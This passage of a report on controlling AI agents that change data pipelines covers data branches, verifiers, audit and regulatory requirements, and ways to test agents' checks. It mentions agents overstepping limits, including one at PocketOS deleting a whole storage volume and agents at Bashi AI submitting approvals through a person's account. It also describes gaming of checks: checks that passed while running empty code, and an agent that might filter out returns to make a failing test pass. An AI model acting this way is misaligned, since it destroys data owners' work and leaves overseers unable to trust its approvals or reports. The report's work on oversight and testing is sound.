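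Separate credentials matter for data platforms too, because an administrator who starts a session in Genie Code or CoCo gives the agent administrator permissions. The shop could avoid this by giving the revenue agent its own account with only a few permissions. It should also recognize that updates can be as destructive as deletions, since an agent with permission to update the revenue table can set every figure in it to zero without deleting a row.

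Backups need testing as well as separation. The longest silent failure in Wu's system was a backup to an external drive, which went unnoticed for 60 days. The operating system had blocked both the backup job and the diagnostic tools, and Wu's system recorded the tools' empty output as normal. Periodically restoring a backup and checking its contents would have exposed the problem much sooner.

The last control is a log of every action, kept where the agent can't edit it. If a person, a script and an agent share a token, the log can't show which of them acted. To Railway, the deletion looked like any other authenticated request, such as one from a deployment script. Bashi AI had the same difficulty telling who acted when an agent submitted approvals through Manji's account.

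These controls would probably have limited the damage at PocketOS, but they do little about errors such as a revenue table that includes returns. An agent that computes revenue needs permission to write it somewhere, and that same permission lets it write a wrong total.

### Publishing every table or none

However, the agent does not need to write directly to production. Programmers usually change code on a branch, a separate version that they merge into the main one after review. A data branch is a similar separate version for tables. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data platform Bauplan implements data branches. Three of the paper's six authors work for Bauplan, which sells the platform.

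Bauplan doesn't copy all the tables for each experiment, because that would take too long. When a job writes to a table, the platform saves the new data in new files and leaves the old ones unchanged. The set of files that make up a table at one moment is a snapshot. A commit lists the current snapshot of every table, and a branch is a name that points to a commit. A new branch therefore starts with exactly the data in production and takes up almost no space.

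If the shop's agent wanted to change the revenue code, it would go like this:

1. The agent creates a branch from production, which Bauplan calls "main".
2. It runs the new code on the branch. The code reads the real orders, but the new revenue table exists only on the branch, and the accountants still see the old one.
3. A check examines the tables on the branch.
4. An engineer reviews the result and merges the branch.
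5. Main switches to the new snapshots of all the changed tables in a single step.

If the check fails, main stays as it was, and the engineer can query the faulty tables on the branch to find out why.

Step 4 is optional. The sample code in *GitLake* merges the branch without human approval as soon as the run succeeds and the check passes. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, explain that human review becomes necessary if the company removes the agent's permission to merge into main. A branch is therefore a good place to require approval, but permissions have to enforce that requirement.

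Publishing all of a run's tables together prevents a problem that checks on single tables miss. *GitLake* illustrates this with three tables, Parent, Child and Grandchild. Child is computed from Parent, and Grandchild from Child. The first run succeeds and leaves versions P\*, C\* and G\* in production. The second run writes a new Parent, P\*\*, and crashes before reaching Child. Production now contains P\*\*, C\* and G\*, an unintended mix of versions from two runs.

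In the shop example, Parent could be the cleaned orders, Child the daily revenue and Grandchild the monthly revenue. Revenue excludes returns. Suppose the first run happens before the customer returns order 1002, and the second run happens after.

| State of production | Order 1002 (Parent) | Revenue for 3 March (Child) | Revenue for March so far (Grandchild) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | completed | 90 | 140 |
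| Second run crashes, writing directly to production | returned | 90 | 140 |
| Second run crashes on a branch | completed | 90 | 140 |
| Second run succeeds | returned | 60 | 110 |

In the second row, every table is valid by itself. The orders are up to date, and the revenue tables match the output of an earlier successful run. A dashboard that reads all three gets no indication that they are inconsistent with each other.

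Bauplan prevents this by automatically running each pipeline on a temporary branch. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same system, lists the steps. The platform opens the branch, writes the tables to it, runs the tests there, and merges only if neither the code nor the tests raise an error. In the third row, production is out of date but consistent. That is better for most reports, provided that the failed run also sets off an alarm. Otherwise the shop could go on using last week's figures without knowing it.

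The same paper, written in early 2026, says that Snowflake and Databricks then had no ready-made way to publish a whole pipeline like this. This claim comes from a competitor and may no longer be true.

### What the production figures measure

Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, according to *GitLake*. Creating a branch takes 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, and about one in 10,000 attempted merges conflicts. The total number of branches is less clear, because *GitLake* mentions hundreds of thousands, which customers would reach within a week or two at the weekly rate it reports, while the earlier paper mentions millions.

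Whichever total is right, the figures show that branching is fast enough for agents that try many versions of a pipeline, but not how many of the merged tables were correct. The low conflict rate is weak evidence that the merged changes were compatible, because a merge presumably reports a conflict only if both sides changed the same table. For example, one agent could remove returns from daily revenue on its branch while another builds a monthly report from the old daily figures on a second branch. Both merges would succeed, and the daily and monthly reports would use different definitions of revenue.

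### A failed run that gets back into production

The researchers also tested their design with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break its rules. They wanted to know whether production could still end up with a mixture of old and new tables, and Alloy found a way:

1. A run writes the new Parent, P\*\*, to its temporary branch and then crashes.
2. The platform leaves the branch open so that somebody can investigate.
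3. Another agent starts its own branch from the abandoned one and does some unrelated work there.
4. That agent merges its branch into main, and P\*\* comes along with the change.

Main again holds a new Parent next to an old Child and Grandchild. The platform permits every step in this sequence. An engineer reviewing the second agent's work could easily miss the problem, because the crashed run is part of the branch's history and is unrelated to the task under review.

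Hiding abandoned branches would close this gap, and ordinary databases such as Postgres do the equivalent. But it would also stop agents from reusing finished work. If computing Parent took three hours and Child then crashed because of a typing error, an agent with access to the abandoned branch could start from it, correct the error and avoid recomputing Parent. Sheng and colleagues want to allow this, so they leave closing the gap to future work. Until then, a company could let agents continue from an abandoned branch but block the merge unless the later run has rebuilt every table that depends on the changed one.

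The result comes from a model, and the papers don't report it happening to a customer. The model also assumes that the underlying storage handles each individual table correctly. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about the general claim that branches keep production consistent, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing it about their own product.

### What must a change show before it can merge?

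How far a merge can be trusted depends on the check in step 3. Tagliabue and Greco, who both work for Bauplan, borrow an idea from computer security called proof-carrying code. The user of a program sets conditions in advance, its author must supply evidence that the program meets them, and the user checks that evidence. If the evidence is hard to fake, the user doesn't need to trust the author.

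In their version, the owner of the data writes a verifier, which is a function of the form

verifier: branch → yes or no.

The agent can work on its branch in any way. When it has finished, the verifier examines the branch's tables, and the branch can be merged only if the verifier approves. For the revenue table, the verifier might recompute the total of all completed orders and compare it with the new daily figures, or check that February's revenue still matches the signed-off accounts.

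The verifier tests only the tables on the branch, whereas a proof in the original sense covers every possible input, so "proof" is a loose term here. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that their verifiers have less to do with formal properties than with the business meaning of the tables. The agent doesn't have to explain or prove anything either, because it only submits its tables for someone else's test to accept or reject.

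The arrangement is still better than self-verification, since the agent neither chooses the test nor interprets the result. In the self-healing pipeline in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, the platform runs the engineer's registered acceptance test independently of the agent. This verifier is only a first filter, because an engineer then reviews the branch and merges it. If a company merged branches on the verifier's result alone, as the sample code in *GitLake* does, it would rely on the owner having thought of every mistake that matters.

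Tagliabue and Greco tried the method on a pipeline that builds two tables from New York taxi data. They deliberately broke it with incompatible versions of two Python libraries, a real problem from 2024. The agent had to read the error logs, create a branch, change the library version and rerun the pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed these steps in a sample run. Other models, including GPT-5-mini, failed, but none affected production.

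This is useful evidence that a bad agent can fail harmlessly on a branch, but it doesn't test the verifier, because the planted fault was obvious. The paper reports no success rates and is presented as a demonstration of feasibility. Its answer to whether agents can push silent bugs to production is "No (as in, no more than humans can)". The experiment doesn't support that comparison, and whether it holds depends entirely on the verifier.

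According to the paper, Snowflake with dbt could not support this kind of repair as of October 2025. The general approach is no longer unique to Bauplan, since Databricks has designed Genie ZeroOps to work similarly.

### What a branch leaves unprotected

A branch keeps an agent's changes out of production, but the agent can still read the data on the branch. Since a branch starts with production data, the shop's agent would see real customers' names and addresses unless its permissions exclude those columns. Bauplan runs pipeline code without internet access, so the code can't send that data anywhere. But the agent itself normally runs outside the platform, and whatever it reads goes to a language model.

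Branches also depend on the storage beneath them. If an agent drops a table on Bauplan, an engineer can restore it, because the old files still exist and an earlier commit lists them. The agent at PocketOS instead deleted the whole storage volume. An agent with a credential for the storage beneath a branching system could delete the files of every branch and every earlier version at once. Bauplan's agents get no direct access to the files, and a company that builds its own branching system would need the same rule.

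The larger gap is that a wrong change can be isolated, pass its check and merge without trouble. If the new code counts returns as revenue, the daily revenue, monthly revenue and sales forecast will all start including them at the same time. Publishing the tables together also removes a clue, because after a half-finished run somebody might notice that the monthly figure doesn't equal the sum of the days.

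Rollback can remove the error once someone has noticed it. Railway's 48 hours are plenty for a deleted database, which customers will report the same morning. They would be too short for many silent errors, given the median of 72 hours in *Evaluation Blindness* and the 60 days in Wu's system. Data platforms can keep old snapshots for longer, but companies usually delete them eventually to save storage. The shop should therefore base the retention period on how long its errors tend to stay hidden. If the accountants close the books once a quarter, 30 days of snapshots won't go back far enough.

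Rollback can also leave tables inconsistent or remove later changes. The sample code in *GitLake* restores a single table, Child, to its version from before a merge. Restoring only that table leaves a new Parent next to an old Child, the mixture that the temporary branches are meant to prevent. Restoring all the tables avoids this but removes every change made since. If the shop discovers on 10 March that a change from 3 March was wrong, it has to go back a week, correct the code and reload that week's orders. This works only if the pipeline can process old records again without counting them twice.

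A rollback can't undo what people have already done based on wrong data. It can correct the revenue figure for March, but it can't withdraw a tax return filed with the wrong figure or cancel an order for stock that a manager placed because sales looked high.

This puts pressure on the review before the merge, and Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon. If the shop's agent proposes 50 changes a week and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them takes a little over eight hours. Reviewing 500 changes a week would take about 83 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs.

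They suggest separating getting an answer from publishing an official table. Users could query several unmerged branches at once and accept a partial answer to get it sooner. A manager who asks about 3 March might learn that one branch gives 60 and another gives 90. That range may be good enough for deciding how many staff to schedule, and nobody has to review either branch. The monthly accounts need one number, but the accountants can at least see from the disagreement which day to check.

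## What do auditors and regulators require when no person reviewed a change?

A company that can't review 500 changes a week may let some of them merge once they pass a check, with no human review. For most internal reports, no law prevents this. If the company sells shares on a US stock exchange, though, its published accounts depend on its revenue table. US law then requires effective controls, meaning procedures that prevent or find errors, and holds executives responsible for them, but it doesn't require a person to read every change to the table.

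### A change that nobody read

Suppose that in late November an engineer asks an agent to make the nightly revenue job faster. The agent rewrites the query and accidentally drops the filter that excludes returned orders. It checks that each date appears once and that no total is missing or negative. Both checks pass, and the agent merges the change. In December, customers buy goods worth 12 million and return goods worth 1 million. The accounts should show revenue of 11 million, but they show 12 million.

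Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports, and management must assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The Act does not specify who must approve a change to a query.

The executives can't pass their responsibility to the company that made the agent. On 3 December 2026, Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a statement on "super intelligence" (the US administration's term for AI) in financial reporting. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl wrote that management remains responsible for the accuracy of the accounts and for the controls, and can't transfer this responsibility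 to technology suppliers. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the statement's subtitle as "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", which suggests that it is a reminder of existing duties, not a new rule.

### The evidence an auditor would want

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing US-listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for financial-reporting controls, an auditor often starts with a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts. At each important step, the auditor asks the staff what the procedure requires. An auditor who followed a returned order through the shop's systems would find it in December's revenue, and nobody could explain why, because nobody had read the new query.

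An explanation from the agent would carry little weight. The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking questions, observing, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Answers to questions are never enough by themselves. An agent's closing message that "all checks passed" is at best an answer to a question, but the auditor can inspect its stored query log as a document.

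The standard has no checklist for code written by agents. Applied to the revenue change, its general requirements might lead to these questions:

| The auditor's question | Evidence | Can an automated check supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with authority ask for the change? | The original request and the person's role | It can keep the record, but a person must have made the request |
| Did any change bypass the process? | A full list of production changes, matched to approvals | Yes, and it can cover every change instead of a sample |
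| Did the tests run on the version that went live? | Test results stored with the code version | Yes |
| Who approved it? | The approval record | It can identify the account, but not always who made the decision |
| Is December's total right? | A new calculation from orders and refunds | Yes, if it doesn't reuse the agent's query |
| Should revenue include returns? | The company's accounting policy | No |

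Automated checks can therefore supply much of the evidence. The requirement in the second row may be easier to satisfy with agents than with people, as long as the logs are complete and the agent can't edit them.

The auditor can also object when the numbers are right. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether the controls could reasonably be expected to miss an error and on how large that error might be, not on whether one occurred. If customers had returned nothing in December, the total would have been correct, but the shop would still have had no control that could catch the missing filter. A year of correct figures doesn't prove that a control works either, because the auditor has to test the control directly.

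A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss an error large enough to matter to investors. The auditor must then conclude that the controls are not effective. Restoring the filter on 30 December would correct the accounts but not the weakness. A new control has to run long enough before the year ends for the auditor to test it.

### A later check can make up for a missing review

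A company can offset the weakness of unreviewed changes without having a person read every query. AS 2201 allows it to rely on a compensating control, which is another control that covers the same risk, if that control is precise enough to catch an error that matters.

Suppose the accountants compare each month's revenue with the payment provider's records. The provider received 12 million in December and refunded 1 million, so the accountants expect 11 million, but the reported total is 12 million. After allowing for refunds still being processed, they would trace the rest of the difference to the query. A manager who investigates only figures more than 10% away from the forecast would probably miss the error. If the forecast was 11.5 million, the reported total is about 4% above it.

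The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body backed by five accounting and auditing associations, describes a similar case in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). An AI process recorded expected supplier costs based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The accountants found the gap in their month-end comparison, but the error delayed closing the books and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changed billing patterns and a review of the process at each month-end.

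A monthly comparison is a reasonable safeguard for figures the company publishes quarterly, but a weaker one for a table that managers use every morning.

### Does an agent's check count as an automated control?

Auditors usually regard an automated control as lower risk than one a person performs, as long as the company also controls who can change its programs. AS 2201 allows benchmarking, which means that once an auditor has tested an automated control, they can rely on it in later years without repeating the test if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the company's general controls over its systems still work.

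A fixed query that compares revenue with receipts minus refunds fits this description well. An agent's own check fits it badly, because the agent may choose different tests each time and a new model version may interpret the same instructions differently. A good check yesterday is therefore little evidence that today's check is good.

Even fixed controls can go out of date. The standard's example is a control designed for a file with only positive amounts, which stops being effective when somebody starts posting negative ones. The shop would have this problem if its order system began to record returns as negative sales. An agent's old test that no amount is negative would then reject correct data, and an agent might try to fix the failure by filtering out the returns.

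The alternative is to treat the agent like an employee who performs a control. Under the standard, the auditor would then assess whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence. A company could measure the agent's competence, but the agent's authority can only come from a manager's permission. That manager would have to justify the permission to the auditor.

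COSO treats AI output as a claim that needs validation, and it defines when a company relies on AI. For example, if an AI system matches accounting entries to invoices and a manager approves the entries by looking only at the AI's output, the company relies on the AI. The company should then keep the prompt, the settings, the model version and a record of how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching for at least a sample of entries, COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence about the AI.

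By that definition, a company that skips review because an agent's check passed is relying on AI. It would need to be able to show the auditor which model ran in November and what instructions the model had, and a green tick in the release system wouldn't contain either piece of information.

A vendor's assurance report won't fill this gap. It can help an auditor if it includes tests of whether the vendor's controls worked, but those tests cover the vendor's systems and can't show that an agent understood the shop's definition of revenue. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, raised the same concern in June 2026, asking whether managers even know which of their suppliers' systems use AI.

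### Why shouldn't the author be the only approver?

Change management is a company's procedure for requesting, testing, approving and releasing changes to its systems. Separation of duties divides those steps so that no one person controls them all. This protects against mistakes the author would overlook and against fraud, since someone who wanted to inflate revenue would need an accomplice.

*AS 2110*, the PCAOB's standard for assessing risks, requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. Its list of computer-system risks includes unauthorised program changes and technical staff who have more access than their work requires.

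An agent can widen that access without anybody changing a permission. Suppose a sales manager can't edit the revenue query but can send requests to an agent that can edit and merge it. The manager can then change the revenue figure through the agent. When the shop reviews who has access to production, it should count everyone who can instruct the agent.

AS 2201 doesn't flatly prohibit people from approving their own changes. A small company may have too few accounting staff to divide every duty, and in that case the standard directs the auditor to evaluate what the company does instead. For a company with one data engineer, the accountants' monthly comparison might be enough. A large company would find it harder to argue that it couldn't spare a second approver.

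None of the US texts here directly addresses whether that approver could be another agent. COSO recommends comparisons between independent AI models, among other methods, and it also recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. That separation is missing if one team writes the instructions for both agents. An engineer could tell the first agent to count returns as revenue and the second to accept it, and the log would list two agents for a decision made by one person.

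It is more useful to ask whether any single person can change both the work and the standard for accepting it than to count agents. If the same data team runs two agents, someone usually can. That might change if the accountants wrote the acceptance test, the engineers couldn't alter it, and the release system blocked any change that failed it. Responsibility would then be divided between two groups of people, even if no person read the query. This would protect fairly well against fraud by an engineer, but less well against honest mistakes that the test doesn't cover.

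Approval records can also make duties look more separate than they are. An auditor who inspected only Bashi AI's records could not have distinguished Manji's own approvals from those made by the agents. The auditor would have had to question people and compare their answers with the agents' logs.

COSO's advice for data transformations is stricter than the auditing standards. COSO recommends formal approval of every rule change, automated tests for every rule, a comparison of the data before and after, and approval from several departments if the output affects financial reports. Under this advice, the shop's accountants would have had to approve the November change. But KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from supporting guidance such as the AI paper, so departing from the paper wouldn't by itself break a rule.

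### Banks

Banks also have to produce reliable figures about risk. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting risk data. The principles are meant for the largest banks, and national supervisors decide how to apply them.

The BCBS 239 principles apply directly to pipelines. A bank might lend 40 million to a company through one branch and 20 million through another. If a pipeline treats two spellings of the company's name as two companies, the risk report will show two moderate borrowers instead of one that owes 60 million. Under BCBS 239, banks should control risk data as strongly as accounting data and reconcile it with its sources. They should also have their ability to produce this data independently validated. That validation covers the bank's overall process for producing the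 data and doesn't require a person to approve each change.

BCBS 239 recommends automating most of this work, because manual steps introduce errors, and keeping human intervention mainly for professional judgement. A bank could cite it to support an automatic reconciliation, but less easily to support an agent that decides by itself whether two borrowers are the same company.

US guidance on model risk does not cover simple queries or AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other bank regulators in April, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so a query that adds up loans is not a model. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

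| Part of the bank's system | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model that estimates loan losses | Yes |
| The data that goes into that model | Yes, as part of assessing the model |
| A query that adds up outstanding loans | No |
| The agent that wrote the query | No |

For the models it does cover, the guidance describes "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and influence criticise a model and get it changed. An agent's check of its own query would not be independent enough to qualify. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance leaves banks to work out suitable controls for agents under their own risk policies.

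The EU has a more specific rule for financial firms. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and similar firms to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. The detailed rules under the Act require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. Two agents in the same data team would probably belong to the same function. Because the requirement is about functions, it doesn't settle whether an agent in an independent department could give the approval.

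### When the EU AI Act applies to a pipeline

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A pipeline that computes the shop's revenue is not high-risk, even if an AI agent wrote it. The duties would apply if the shop built a system that used customers' credit risk to decide who could pay in instalments.

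Among other duties, the provider would then have to train and test the system on data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It would also have to manage steps such as cleaning and combining that data. The system must automatically record events while it operates, and people must be able to oversee its use, understand its limits and override its output. A company that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

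If an agent's faulty join duplicated customers with several late payments in the training data, the shop could therefore breach the duty on data quality. But the duty on human oversight concerns the use of the finished credit system, so it doesn't require a person to approve the join. The Act does require at least two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

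These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machines. A company building a credit system now would still be wise to record how its agents prepare the data, because this will be difficult to reconstruct later.

### Guidance written for agents

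Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can access, keeping people accountable for them, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people may approve too readily once they trust a system. Under it, the shop might let an agent change a draft table freely but require approval before the new figures enter the accounts.

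The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risk. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for agents, including how an agent proves its identity and what it may do on a person's behalf. Such standards could help an auditor tell an agent's approval from a person's, but they wouldn't establish whether the agent's approval is sufficient.

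### Which texts require a person?

| Text | What must a person do? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Two executives certify the accounts | Yes, for US-listed companies |
| PCAOB's standard on controls | No fixed task for each change; the controls must be effective | Yes, for auditors |
| COSO's AI guidance | Check AI output in proportion to the risk | No |
| BCBS 239 | Step in where professional judgement is needed | Through national supervisors |
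| Federal Reserve's model guidance | Challenge models; the guidance excludes agents | No |
| EU rules on financial firms' systems | No named person; an independent function approves changes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Oversee the use of a high-risk system | Yes, from the postponed dates |
| Singapore's framework | Approve important actions | No |

None of these texts expressly requires a person to read each change to an ordinary pipeline, and none establishes that a passing check by the agent is enough. A privately owned shop that uses its revenue table only for internal planning may face no specific rule, although its bank or a future buyer could ask how it produces its figures.

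US regulators have so far chosen not to write detailed rules on this. Dusza said in June that AI was changing too fast for anything "prescriptive or definitive", and pointed companies to COSO and the SEC's existing guidance. A year earlier, another SEC official, Anita Doutt, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an AI system's steps as two safeguards (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting*, 2025). The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, warned in August that AI built into everyday accounting software can influence reports without anyone noticing, and that it changes what audit evidence looks like.

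More specific requirements may follow. CalCPA, the California accountants' association, reports that the PCAOB asked the public in 2026 how to update its standards for AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the bank regulators planned a similar request about generative and agentic AI but had not issued it as of July. Until the PCAOB and the bank regulators decide, each company has to persuade its own auditor, and two auditors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent.

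## How can an organisation test whether its agents' checks are good enough to skip review?

To persuade an auditor that some changes can go live without review, a company needs to know how many faulty changes get past its agent's checks. It can start with low-effort tests, in which its engineers plant faults to see whether the checks catch them, and then have people audit changes that the agent has passed.

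### Planting known faults

In the simplest test, an engineer breaks a pipeline on purpose and counts how often the agent's check finds the fault. The test can run on a data branch, which leaves production untouched. *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable set-up on the Bauplan platform. The system opens a branch, records the state of the tables, lets the agent work, compares the result with what the task required, and deletes the branch. It was built to improve the written instructions that agents receive, but it would also work for planted faults.

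The 21 types of fault that Kwok and colleagues used make a good starting list. They include a wrong join key, a shifted date, a renamed column and duplicate records. The engineer should insert the fault into the agent's own finished draft, before the agent starts checking it. An agent that receives the faulty code in a new session will probably catch more faults than it does in everyday work.

The test needs correct pipelines as well as faulty ones, because a check that rejects everything would catch every fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of chip-design code, half of it correct and half faulty. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

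Some checks do not work at all. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, 67 checks ran empty code and passed for months. Wu found them only because a planted violation did not trigger one of them. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a similar case on their company's platform, where a language model scored training data for diversity. The model was instructed to give unbalanced data lower scores, but it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. Wang and Qi recommend testing a check by removing the property it should measure and seeing whether the result changes.

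After that, the number of faults matters. If a check catches 10 of 20, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to 40–60%.

### Why planted faults may be easier than real ones

Even a precise detection rate may be too optimistic if it was measured on planted faults. On 42 chip designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted faults, the models missed 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A planted fault often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of plausible-looking code written by a model.

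Faults invented by a language model aren't necessarily harder to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), when models planted faults without seeing the existing tests, those tests already caught most of the faults. Engineers can also make the test too easy by planting only faults they have prepared for. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a detector found all 32 planted silent failures in one experiment, but also that the faults matched the detector's rules by construction.

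A planted fault also differs from what the agent meant to write, so it can't reproduce the case where the agent misreads a request and builds the same mistake into both its code and its check. To test for that, the organisation could give the agent requests that people have misread before and see what it does.

Past errors are another source of realistic faults. Kwok and colleagues took some of their faults from public code repositories, keeping a case only if the old version showed the problem and the corrected version did not. A company can do the same with its own incidents, but these include only errors that somebody noticed.

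Planted faults are still useful for comparing two checks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which tests that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones. But the share of planted faults a check catches is best treated as an upper estimate of the share of real faults it would catch.

### Breaking correct code to test the tests

A company that relies on fixed acceptance tests should check those tests as well. Meng and colleagues required each task's grading script to give full marks to the correct program and a lower score to the version their experts had altered.

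For the shop, an engineer could alter the approved revenue query in three ways. The correct revenue for 3 March is 60.

| Alteration | Revenue for 3 March | "Each date appears once" | "3 March equals 60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the filter on returned orders | 90 | Passes | Fails |
| Join to payments before adding up | 120 | Passes | Fails |
| Use the shipping date, 5 March | No revenue | Passes | Fails |

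The date test would let all three faults into production. The other test catches them, but only because the sample data includes a return, an order with two payments and an order that shipped late.

If an altered version passes every test, someone has to find out why before counting it as a miss, because some alterations make no difference. For example, a duplicate record changes a sum but not a maximum. *ArrivalBench* discarded five of its deliberately broken pipelines because the changes had no effect that mattered. Mahmud found six "faulty" chip designs that worked correctly. Before they were removed, they made up half of all the faults the models seemed to miss.

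### Running every new pipeline twice

*ArrivalBench* identifies a second run on the same data as the test that takes the least effort to catch a pipeline that is correct only on its first run. If the revenue table shows 110 after the first run and 220 after the second, the pipeline has added the same orders again.

The engineer has to deliver the same records again, because a restarted job that tracks which records it has read will pass without processing anything. A second run also can't show how a pipeline handles late orders or two copies in one batch, so a pipeline that feeds the accounts needs the full set of replay tests.

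### Auditing changes that passed

None of these tests measures how many wrong changes reach production in ordinary work. Measuring that requires people to audit a random sample of the changes the agent passed.

Suppose they audit *n* changes and find no errors. If a share *p* of all passed changes were wrong, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

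*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

With 300 clean audits, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passed changes are wrong. If the rate were 1% or more, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Finding an error raises the bound:

| Changes audited | Upper bound with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
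| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

An agent with the 2.2% error rate calculated earlier from the terminal study would almost certainly fail an audit of 300 changes. It would make six or seven errors on average, and its chance of making none is about one in 800.

The formula assumes that the auditors find every error. If they find only half, 300 clean audits support an error rate below 2%, not below 1%. Auditors who only read the query will miss too many errors, so they should recompute the affected figures from a source that the agent didn't use.

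The bound also assumes that the changes are independent. If an agent used one template for 300 similar tables, the audits are closer to one observation than to 300. When Wang and Qi tested a language model as a judge, all four of its wrong approvals came from one task. To allow for such clustering, *ArrivalBench* bases its bound on 40 tasks instead of 200 pipelines, which gives 7.5% instead of 1.5%.

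Finally, the company has to fix the sample size in advance and count every error. If it restarts the count after each error, it will eventually get 300 clean audits in a row even from an agent that is wrong more than 1% of the time.

Many teams would have to keep better records before they could test this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. An auditor can sample merged changes from version control, but without logs can't tell which checks the agent ran on them.

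### When the bound expires

The bound applies only to the model, instructions and kind of data that were audited. Even a helpful edit to the instructions can change which errors occur. For example, a warning about repeated records made Claude Sonnet 5's pipelines fail silently less often but crash more often. New data can also change which errors occur. If the shop starts offering partial refunds, 300 earlier audits are no evidence that the agent handles those refunds correctly.

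*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how far companies can automate software security, recommends measuring again whenever the model or vendor changes. That is hard to do with audits alone, because 300 audits at ten a week take about seven months, and the vendor may well release a new model in that time. The shop could rerun its planted faults and replay tests on the day of the switch, then review more changes until it has audited enough of the new model's work.

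### When is a review worth its cost?

Auditing gives a company an error rate, but not an answer to whether that rate is acceptable. Reviewing a change saves money on average if

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an undetected error > cost of the review.

Assume that 2.2% of passed changes are wrong, that a reviewer catches half of those, and that a review costs $50. None of these inputs comes from a real company's pipelines. A review then catches an error in 1.1% of cases, so it pays if an undetected error costs more than $50 ÷ 0.011, or about $4,500. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

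| Passed changes that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Cost of a review | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 50% | $50 | $4,500 |
| 15.5% | 50% | $50 | $650 |
| 0.5% | 50% | $50 | $20,000 |
| 2.2% | 20% | $50 | $11,400 |
| 2.2% | 50% | $200 | $18,200 |

The 15.5% in the second row comes from the earlier calculation for an agent that gets 70% of its changes right before checking. With such an agent, almost any error that matters to the business justifies a review.

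If the reviewer also blocks 5% of correct changes, and each false alarm costs $100 to sort out, a review effectively costs about $55 and the threshold rises to $5,000. A company can estimate both of the reviewer's error rates by slipping planted faults and changes known to be correct into the review queue, as long as the system stops the planted faults from merging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults, partly because it helps keep reviewers alert.

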